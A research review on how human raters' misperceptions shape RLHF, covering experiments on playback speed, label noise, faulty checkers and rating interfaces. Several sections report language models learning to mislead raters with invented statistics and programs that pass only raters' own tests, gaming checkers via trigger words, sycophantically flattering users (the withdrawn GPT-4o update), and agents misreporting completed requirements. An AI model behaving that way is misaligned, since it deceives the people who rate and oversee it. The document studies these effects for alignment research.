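Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and kept 146 after attention and quality checks, then dropped eight at random to leave equal groups of 46. They analysed only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on ordinary, less certain ratings could be different.

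The experiment doesn't show that raters' beliefs are usually wrong, or that these participants made a mistake, since seeing a car get into a crash is a good reason to want it to drive more slowly.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a small grid with cliffs, and varied both how often it moved at random and how often the simulated rater thought it did. When the agent never moved at random and the rater knew this, the trained agent's average return was 7.92. When the rater wrongly expected random moves 10% of the time, it was 3.49. When the agent moved at random half the time, the return was −7.36 with an accurate rater and −8.45 with one who expected no random moves. In this grid, underrating a capable agent lowered the return more than overrating a weak one. But mistaken beliefs did not always lower the return. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, raters who expected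 no random moves got better results than accurate ones.

### Order, endings and playback speed

Even raters with accurate beliefs about an agent may be influenced by the order and speed in which they watch its work. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) lists several ways this could distort a comparison between two clips. The first clip might set the standard for the second, raters might judge a clip mainly by its most intense moment and its ending (the peak-end rule), or they might respond to something the agent nearly did. The researchers showed clips side by side to reduce these effects, but they didn't test whether this worked.

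There is little direct evidence on how presentation order affects ratings. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), a small study in which people gave feedback to a cute robot and a plain one, participants rated the first robot they saw 3.86 on average and the second 3.35. The researchers mention order as a possible confounding factor, but the study wasn't designed to test it, and ratings of the second robot varied widely. Randomising the order, as Dandekar and colleagues did, keeps such an effect from favouring one system, although the effect still adds noise to the ratings.

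*Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021) tested how endings affect generosity instead of performance ratings. People watched videos of robots and then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to one of the robots. The average was 512 yen after a video with a positive peak and ending, and 409 yen after one with a negative peak and ending (p = 0.039). Because the peak and the ending changed together, the result can't show how much the ending alone mattered. People can also feel generous towards a robot without thinking it did its job well.

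Speed has a clearer effect on judgements of skill. In *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill*, Kelly, Heller and colleagues (2020) used one-minute videos of 56 human surgeons operating with robotic instruments. They played each video at five speeds, from 0.4 to 3.6 times normal, and recruited 40 members of the public to rate each version. Raters scored five aspects of skill, for a total between 5 and 25.

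Scores rose with playback speed. From the slowest version to the fastest, the estimated increase was about 0.6 points for surgeons whom earlier raters had ranked in the top fifth, and about 1.1 points for those in the bottom fifth. These increases are sizeable given that most surgeons in the full collection had scored between 20 and 22. Ratings of efficiency rose, as one might expect, but so did ratings of qualities such as depth perception and careful handling of tissue, which faster playback does not improve.

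If both recordings in a preference pair play at the same speed, a general increase in scores cancels out, but the narrowing of the gap between scores does not. At the fastest speed, the two groups of surgeons received almost equal scores, and Kelly and colleagues suggest that fast playback hides minor mistakes. People reviewing an hour of an agent's work will be tempted to speed it up, which may make it harder to tell a careful agent from a slightly careless one. This extrapolates from surgery to software, where a mistake may appear as a line of text instead of a clumsy movement.

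In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), people thought a robot arm more competent, confident and natural when it slowed down during a movement than when it sped up, and they thought worse of it when it changed speed more often. Participants often explained that the arm slowed down to hand over an object carefully. They inferred an intention from the timing, much as a user might take a coding agent's long pause as a sign of careful checking.

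Watching only part of a recording can also change the verdict. Kelly and colleagues compared ratings of the first minute of each operation with earlier ratings of a recording of about 15 minutes. When they divided the 56 surgeons into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half based on the first minute, 22 were in the opposite half from the one their earlier ratings had put them in. If the first minute contained no information about the longer recording, about 28 would have switched halves. Differences between the two sets of raters explain some of the switches. Real changes in performance may explain others, since a surgeon who begins awkwardly can go on to operate well.

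## What models learn from mistaken ratings

A rater's mistake changes an AI system's behaviour only if the system learns it during training. To find out when this happens, researchers need to train a model on faulty ratings and have an independent way to tell good outputs from bad ones.

### Training on the approval of hurried raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the work of small language models before and after RLHF. The models are now several generations old, but the study addresses the question directly because the raters didn't know which version had produced an output and the researchers knew the correct answers.

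In one task, the model read a question about a long story, picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but reading all of it would have taken about 15 minutes. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

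The researchers did three training runs, two on story questions and one on programming. For the story questions, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from votes in a public chatbot arena. For programming, the researchers had too few ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the official set. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

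| Task and source of the reward | Rise in raters' approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs became hardly any more correct. The last two columns cover only items that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which ones it failed can't explain the rise. The raters didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540).

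After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more convincing. One answer included invented statistics about academic publishing, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. The models' programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program failed about three quarters of the official tests but passed every test its rater wrote. This is an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

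Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain why the other models misled people, and the flawed rewards appear to be responsible.

### Missing stories in the training setup

The rewards had a larger flaw than the raters' haste. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reports that the experiment's code cut stories off after about 500 tokens during training, roughly a tenth of their average length. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of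 the story.

The model in training usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the reward model based on arena votes, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. In another run, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from access to the full story.

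According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the information was missing by design, because real raters can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned this. They add that judges in an earlier experiment, who also lacked the full story, had other help, such as software that verified quotations.

The replication covered only one of the three training runs and involved no raters. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be very persuasive when it is wrong, but nobody has tested this. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming run, but they found that the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

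The human results still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more correct, and that this misleads people. They are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because the reward model for the story questions judged arguments about stories it hadn't seen. Some real ratings are similar, such as when a rater judges a research summary without checking its sources, but the effect should be smaller when a developer gives raters and models the relevant material.

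### Swapping labels at random

Another way to study the question is to add errors to the ratings deliberately. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random share of 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's public dataset. He trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

The margin is the average difference between the reward for the chosen answer and the reward for the rejected one. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one. Developers usually check accuracy instead, which is the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

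The Bradley-Terry rule explains the difference. If raters prefer A to B with probability P and a random share s of the labels is then swapped, the share of labels that favour A becomes

s + (1 − 2s) × P

Suppose P is 95%, which corresponds to a difference in reward of 3. With 16.3% of labels swapped, 80% of the labels still favour A, and the fitted difference falls by about half, to 1.4. A still ranks first, so accuracy, which depends only on the ranking, is unchanged.

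Wu next tested whether the damaged reward models could still pick good answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the undamaged reward model scored that selection. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as the damage increased, and disappeared when half the labels were swapped. Yet every damaged model scored its own selections higher as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. The undamaged model was itself trained on human ratings, so the test can't show whether the selected answers were good by any other standard.

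It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu swapped 30% of the labels again, this time choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Swapping the smallest-margin pairs removed nearly all the information from the labels. The smaller model then disagreed with the same model trained on unswapped labels on 40% of test pairs, compared with 44% when he swapped a random half of all labels, which leaves no information in them. Swapping the largest-margin pairs produced disagreement on only 23%.

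Real rating mistakes are probably concentrated in comparisons that are hard to judge. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and estimates that the share of noisy labels in public preference datasets ranges from a small fraction to nearly 50%.

### Errors with a pattern

Random swaps don't represent misperception well because they don't depend on what an answer contains. Suppose a tenth of all pairs compare a true, plain answer with a false one that has an invented citation. Raters choose the false answer in 80% of these pairs and make no other mistakes. Only 8% of all labels are wrong, half the share that halved the margin in Wu's smaller model. But the reward model learns to add about 1.4 to an answer's reward for an invented citation, and training will produce more of them. If the same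 number of errors were spread randomly across all pairs, 92% of the labels in these pairs would favour the true answer.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly, using an automatic checker instead of raters. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers and made the checker err on purpose. Random mistakes slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones still rewards right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, so training still favors right answers.

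When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like code and make up the result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, gives final success rates of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format did much less harm, because the model learned to avoid that format.

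The model did not exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time. An illusion rarely fools every rater, but a model may still learn to exploit it, because a reward model comes between the raters and the system in training. If a false answer with an invented citation wins 60% of its comparisons, the reward model can give it a higher score every time. This is an inference from how reward models work, and Egashira and colleagues did not test it.

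### Agreement and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A preference for agreement is one pattern that real ratings do contain. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a preference grows during training. Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get the same reward and all correcting answers get another. Then

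odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(λ × d)

where d is the extra reward for agreeing and λ is how strongly training pursues reward. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 73% of comparisons, so d is 1. When λ is 1, the trained model agrees 40% of the time. When λ is 3, it agrees 83% of the time, more often than the raters themselves chose agreement.

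To test whether existing reward models have this tilt, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased agreement with the user's error on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

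A commercial product showed a similar change in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

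Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. That trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data as the training, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that users enjoyed.

This is good evidence that users' approval can push a widely used model in a harmful direction, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report results for a version trained without the new reward. It also called its explanation an early assessment.

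The case is weaker evidence of misperception because users could read the whole reply, and someone who gives flattery a thumbs-up may recognise it and enjoy it. Shapira and colleagues describe two reasons a rater might favour agreement. The rater may find the agreeing answer kinder without sharing the user's belief, which is a matter of taste. Or the rater may hold the same false belief and think the answer is correct, in which case their picture of the outcome is wrong.

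The second reason should matter more when people rate replies to their own messages, as ChatGPT users do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from the withdrawn update, in which a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet and the model called this "incredibly powerful". A hired rater would probably see the problem with that reply, but the user might well not. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts makes models more sycophantic than training on other people's ratings. An experiment could test this by having prompt writers and other people rate the same replies.

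### Correcting for errors during training

If developers know that mistakes are random and how common they are, they can correct for them by running the earlier formula in reverse. Suppose 62% of labels favour A and 20% of all labels have been swapped at random. The share before the swaps was (0.62 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4), or 70%. This doesn't work for errors that follow a pattern, because an average error rate can't be used to tell which labels are wrong.

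Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead estimate the reliability of each rating. In the Bradley-Terry rule, β sets how closely choices follow differences in reward, and developers normally give every rating the same value. In this method, published in May 2026, a language model acting as a judge looks at the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The rating then gets its own value:

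β = σ(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ sets how much suspected bias is needed to discount a rating, and k sets how sharply the discount takes effect. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a rating with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. When β is close to zero, the rule predicts an almost even choice whatever the rewards are, so the rating has almost no effect on the reward model's training. Because D depends on the answer the rater chose, a rater who avoids a common mistake on a tricky question keeps nearly full influence.

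The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger known biases. In one famous example, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda and say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. The test used simulated raters, not people, and the researchers had them choose the biased answer three times out of four.

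On the larger of two datasets, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before any of this training, about 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the varying β. When the simulated raters chose the biased answer five times out of six, the figure with the varying β was still 53.5%.

The gain depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. The model improved by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, and by at most one point on the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy. This follows from the method, because β can't fall below zero, so the method can ignore a rating but not reverse it. When wrong ratings outnumber right ones three to one, the model learns the right answer only if each right rating counts more than three times as much as each wrong one. If the judge can't tell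 them apart, it weights them equally and the model learns the wrong answer.

Horter and colleagues also needed some correct labels in advance. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types that the judge consistently got backwards, and chose k and θ using questions with known answers. In their data, the biased answer was always wrong, so a judge that spotted the bias had more or less found the right answer. Many rating errors come with no such clue. If raters miss a false claim because it sounds plausible, a judge that finds it just as plausible will not reduce the weight of their ratings.

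Information about how a person arrived at a rating could help here. Horter and colleagues mention earlier work that adjusts β using signals such as clicks and time spent. If a rater never scrolled to the last paragraph, that would be a reason to discount the rating, even if nobody knew what was in the paragraph. But this would also discount ratings from people who had already seen enough to make a sound choice.

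Shapira and colleagues propose a correction only for answers that agree with a user's false belief. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for such answers, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing this agreement. They have not tested it, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To use it, developers would need software that reliably detects agreement and a way to know which of the user's beliefs are false.

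### Automatic checks in place of ratings

Developers can avoid many of these problems by using automatic checks instead of raters. These checks now supply much of the training signal for mathematics and code, so rater error matters less and less for some tasks. A confident tone or an invented citation doesn't raise an answer's score when software compares a final number with the correct one. When someone finds a mistake in a checker, they can fix it for every future answer, which is impossible with an illusion shared by thousands of raters.

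But checkers also measure only part of the outcome. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs with tests. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. The attacker was searching for such repairs, so ordinary training may not find them as often. These tests have the same weakness as the ones that reassured programmers in the experiment on silent defects. Checkers of mathematical answers tend instead to reject correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 answers that one such checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct, often in an unexpected format.

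Someone also has to decide what the checker should accept. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that engineers can often fix a faulty checker, while mistakes in the reference answers remain a bottleneck. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of database-query tasks, 62% of which had annotation errors. The table shows where human judgment still plays a part.

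| Task | What the check examines | What still rests on a person's view |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known answer | The final answer | Whether the reference answer is right and the reasoning is sound |
| Programming | The program's behaviour in tests | Whether the tests cover what the user needs |
| Formal proofs | Whether the proof establishes a formal statement | Whether that statement expresses the intended problem |
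| Medical or scientific answers | A judge model's scores on a list of criteria | Whether the criteria are the right ones |
| Creative writing, tone and images | Often a judge model's overall opinion | Most of what makes the output good |

In the last two rows, a model often replaces the human rater, and judge models make errors of their own. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge model can approve an answer consisting only of a colon. In another experiment, five of ten training runs against a judge model collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

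A better judge doesn't fix bad criteria, either. In one experiment on medical answers, a weak judge credited a model with meeting new criteria as training went on, and the share of these credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share showed no such growth. Yet when other judge models compared the answers without the list of criteria, they chose the original, untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to satisfy a list that left out much of what those judges based their choices on.

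Scripts can check some results of an agent's work, such as whether a file exists or a booking went through. Gupta and Joshi found audits of such scripts but no studies of how their errors affect training. A script can't check whether the booked flight suits the traveller unless somebody has written down in advance everything the traveller cares about.

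## Trials of rating interfaces

Developers still depend on raters for work that no script can check, but they can change what raters see, how they answer and when they answer. Researchers have tried all three, but few of their trials compare ratings with an independently known truth. Many instead measure how well raters agree with one another or with earlier raters.

### Splitting answers into claims

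A rater who compares two long answers has to remember one while reading the other, and may not finish either. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tested an interface meant to make this easier. It uses GPT-4 to split each sentence into claims that each carry one piece of information. For example, a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing and another about directing. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers, and raters can still read the original text.

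The researchers recruited 160 people through Prolific. Each person made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. The ten pairs came from Anthropic's public dataset, and the researchers chose answers of similar length that required no specialist knowledge. Raters matched the dataset's labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (p = 0.029). They took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison with DxHF. The gain was 6.4 points among raters who were less than fully certain, but this figure is harder to interpret because the interface may have changed who felt certain.

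The labels record what earlier raters chose, so the gain may come from better reading or just from closer agreement with other people. If the earlier rater missed a false statement, someone who catches it with DxHF counts as wrong. The labels also seem unreliable, since raters in the experiments by Wu and by de Langis and colleagues often disagreed with them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF moved answers towards the consensus. They see this as a way to reduce rushed judgements but worry that the interface could introduce a bias of its own.

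A developer could get a similar gain by hiring more people. If three raters each match the label 61.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote matches it 67% of the time. Using three raters takes far more than 18 seconds, though, and doesn't correct mistakes they share.

Before the experiment with people, the researchers simulated raters with a language model and varied β, which sets how closely choices follow preferences. Splitting the text helped when β was low, but the benefit levelled off when β was high. The simulated raters scored every claim, so they can't show whether the interface stops people from skipping text.

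A smaller experiment with 36 people tested which features mattered. Raters matched the labels 66.7% of the time with the full interface, 65.7% without the lines and 63% without the grey shading. Each figure comes from 108 comparisons, so the full interface produced only one more match than the version without the lines and four more than the version without the shading, which is too small a difference to show which feature helps.

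Splitting an answer also means that raters see a rewritten version of it. The researchers told GPT-4 to keep to the original words, but it sometimes changed or added some, so it could restore a missing "not" before the rater noticed the error. The shading could also hide errors. If the software fades the claim that contains the only serious error, it does so for every rater, which makes the resulting mistake systematic. Shi and colleagues advise against using DxHF to judge tone, style or coherence, which depend on the whole text. One participant liked the detailed comparison but warned that "analysis on its own can be misleading".

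### Marking where the fault is

An overall score for an image doesn't show what the rater noticed. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) collected more detailed feedback on about 18,000 generated images. Three raters per image clicked on places that seemed implausible or didn't match the prompt, and on any words in the prompt that were depicted wrongly. They then gave the image four scores from 1 to 5. On about 85% of images, the three raters' scores were within one point of each other.

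The researchers used the marks to train a model to predict where faults would be, then had software redraw those areas. But they did not compare these raters with others who gave only scores, so their results don't show whether marking helps people notice more. They also averaged the three raters' marks, so a fault that only one person saw counts a third as much as one that everyone saw. This is sensible if that person was mistaken, but it gives too little weight to the best information available if the other two missed something.

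*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, published in May 2026, compared marking faults in images with scoring the images. Six professionals with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning scored each of 90 images from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from artefacts, and also painted over faulty areas with a digital brush. Software converted the painted areas into a score equal to the share of the image's pixels they covered.

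The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement coefficient is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.39 for the scores and 0.82 for the brush. The share of images with extreme disagreement, where the highest and lowest ratings were at least 40% of the scale apart, fell from 62.2% with the scores to zero with the brush.

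The fall to zero is limited evidence of better agreement, because extreme disagreement on the brush scale requires one rater to paint at least 40% more of the picture than another, and few faults are that large. When the researchers later used the brush to compare four image generators, the average painted area was between 0.2% and 0.5% of the image. The rise in α is better evidence, because α accounts for how widely the scores vary. But the brush score doesn't depend on where the paint is, so a rater who paints the left hand and one who paints an equally large right hand count as agreeing completely.

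Raters can also agree more without their ratings being less distorted. If six raters all overlook a guitar's slack strings, they will leave them unpainted and agree that nothing is wrong. Testing for distortion would require images with faults in known places, but these raters judged ordinary generated images. With the brush, a small but serious fault, such as a sixth finger, also counts for less than a smear across a wall. The researchers acknowledge that raters can't easily paint something that is missing, such as a finger.

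The same raters judged whether the text in images matched the prompt. In the most detailed method, they marked each expected word as right or wrong and marked any gap where extra text appeared. For a sign that should read "OPEN 24 HOURS", this means checking three words and four gaps.

| Method | Agreement (α) | Extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 0.63 | 28.8% |
| One score from 1 to 5 | 0.81 | 18.8% |
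| Each word and gap separately | 0.89 | 3.9% |

Checking each gap draws attention to the repeated and missing words that readers tend to overlook. The researchers reported only how well the raters agreed, although they could easily have established the right answers here by comparing the spelling letter by letter.

Raters sometimes can't judge an image because they don't know what it should look like. When asked about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters, the six raters answered "unsure" 63% of the time, but only 2.5% of the time with three reference photographs beside the image. Agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.57, which is well within the margin of error, and to 0.64 when raters could give a degree of similarity instead of yes or no. The photographs made raters much more willing to answer but did not clearly make them more consistent. Software chose the photographs, and a wrong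 one would mislead every rater in the same way.

### Summaries of an agent's work

An agent's log is usually too long to read in full, so the interface has to select from it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found in their first study that people missed errors in such logs. They then tried three kinds of summary with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a short text justifying the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. The third was a specification, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would not bring guests.

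The researchers prepared the summaries by hand but based them on the agent's own account. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist did too. Participants could open the full log at any time.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
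| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each design had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. People spent over two minutes longer with the specification, which could explain some of its advantage.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A box in a flowchart shows what the agent set out to do, such as reading the reviews of each hike. The viewer then assumes that the agent opened the right page, found the reviews and understood them. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that every step worked. If an agent carries out each of five sensible steps correctly 90% of the time, it completes all five without a mistake only 59% of the time.

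The presence of evidence could have the same effect. Some participants trusted an answer because screenshots accompanied it, although they had not looked at every one. Search Arena's voters may have done something similar when they rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones.

People use the process to orient themselves, so hiding it does not fully solve the problem. Participants went back to the full log eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One participant said the specification left the context "very torn apart".

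The researchers then combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with an ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

| Measure | Ordinary log | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
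| Time taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. Participants therefore caught no more errors with the new design, and did slightly better with it only because they accepted two more right answers.

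Confidence also became less useful for spotting mistaken ratings. With the ordinary log, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a developer could have given less weight to low-confidence ratings. With the new design, that difference disappeared. These averages come from few judgements, and the margin of error for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. The researchers suspect that confidence rose because of the green check marks beside completed requirements, which looked just as reassuring when the agent had misreported its work. Many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the designs.

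Drawing attention to assumptions doesn't reliably help either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts, some with prompts meant to make them think harder. Those given the prompt about assumptions were the least accurate group, below people given no prompt. The ranking may be partly due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that listing assumptions helps people find errors.

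### Help from another AI system

An AI system can also look for faults and show the rater what it finds. This can help because checking a specific criticism is easier than searching for an unknown fault. For example, a programmer who would never think to test refunds can quickly check a warning that the code ignores them. But raters may adopt the system's mistakes, and those who see the same advice may all adopt the same ones.

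How the assistant presents its findings may affect this risk. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters who worked alone with raters who had various forms of AI help. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgement did significantly worse than unaided raters, with a little under half the odds of giving the correct label. For example, if unaided raters were right 70% of the time, these raters would be right about 52% of the time.

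Raters who saw the AI's judgement alone, or evidence and reasoning without a judgement, also did worse than unaided raters, but not significantly so. This is only weak evidence that an interface should show what the AI found and withhold its judgement. Some of the non-significant effects were almost as large as the smallest significant one.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested AI suggestions on 122 questions that the AI was unsure about, where human judgement should help most. People adopted the suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Suggestions made them more accurate on questions the AI got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong. The researchers also had people answer parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer, and found no such imbalance. This result is a reason to have raters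 form their own view before they see anyone else's.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (October 2026) reports the most recent and smallest study of full written critiques, a feasibility study based on one paper submitted to a machine learning conference. Four people who worked from the same AI-written critique rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Anchoring by the shared critique could explain the narrower range, and the researchers name excessive anchoring as a problem for future designs. With four raters and one paper, the difference could also easily be chance. The paper's correct rating is unknown, so the closer agreement could be an improvement or a shared mistake.

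In the other half of the study, an AI system read the original reviewers' comments and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. It inferred a 6 for the reviewer who had given a 3. The AI may have misread the comments, but Wu's experiment on choice blindness is an independent reason to be cautious about treating a rater's written reasons as a record of the judgement.

### Rating after the consequences

Raters have to guess less when rating advice if they know its consequences. *RLHS* describes a method called hindsight simulation, which delays the rating until the rater has seen a simulated result. One model gives a customer advice, and another simulates what the customer does with it and what happens next.

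In the main test, a chatbot helped customers choose between three products. The chatbot could see every feature and price, while customers had to ask about the features. The researchers scored the true value of each conversation as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought an item that lacked a required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when a suitable item cost $1,000 scored 0.67.

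A language model simulated the customer and supplied all the training ratings. The table shows the results for one of the chatbots, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| When the simulated customer gave the rating | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

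The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers with false claims, such as that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that no television had 8K resolution.

The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people, who received a requirement, asked the chatbot questions and decided whether to buy. Right after the decision, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight scored 3.69. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, measured by how often people chose to return what they had bought, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

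The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is an unusually direct measure of the gap between a reconstructed picture and an outcome, because the same people rated the same conversation before and after learning the truth. But people made no real purchases, and no human ratings went into the training. The experiment shows that people were better off with a chatbot trained on a language model's hindsight, but it doesn't test whether training on people's hindsight ratings would work as well.

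The method depends on a simulation that will sometimes be wrong. *RLHS* argues that these errors do less harm than a customer's false expectations, because the chatbot can't influence them. When a customer has to predict the outcome, the chatbot can improve its rating by raising the customer's hopes. The simulator works from the product data and does not read the conversation, so even if a false claim about 8K affects which product the customer buys, the simulated product still has its real features. The results with the smaller simulator support this argument, since it predicted outcomes less accurately but still produced a chatbot with positive true value.

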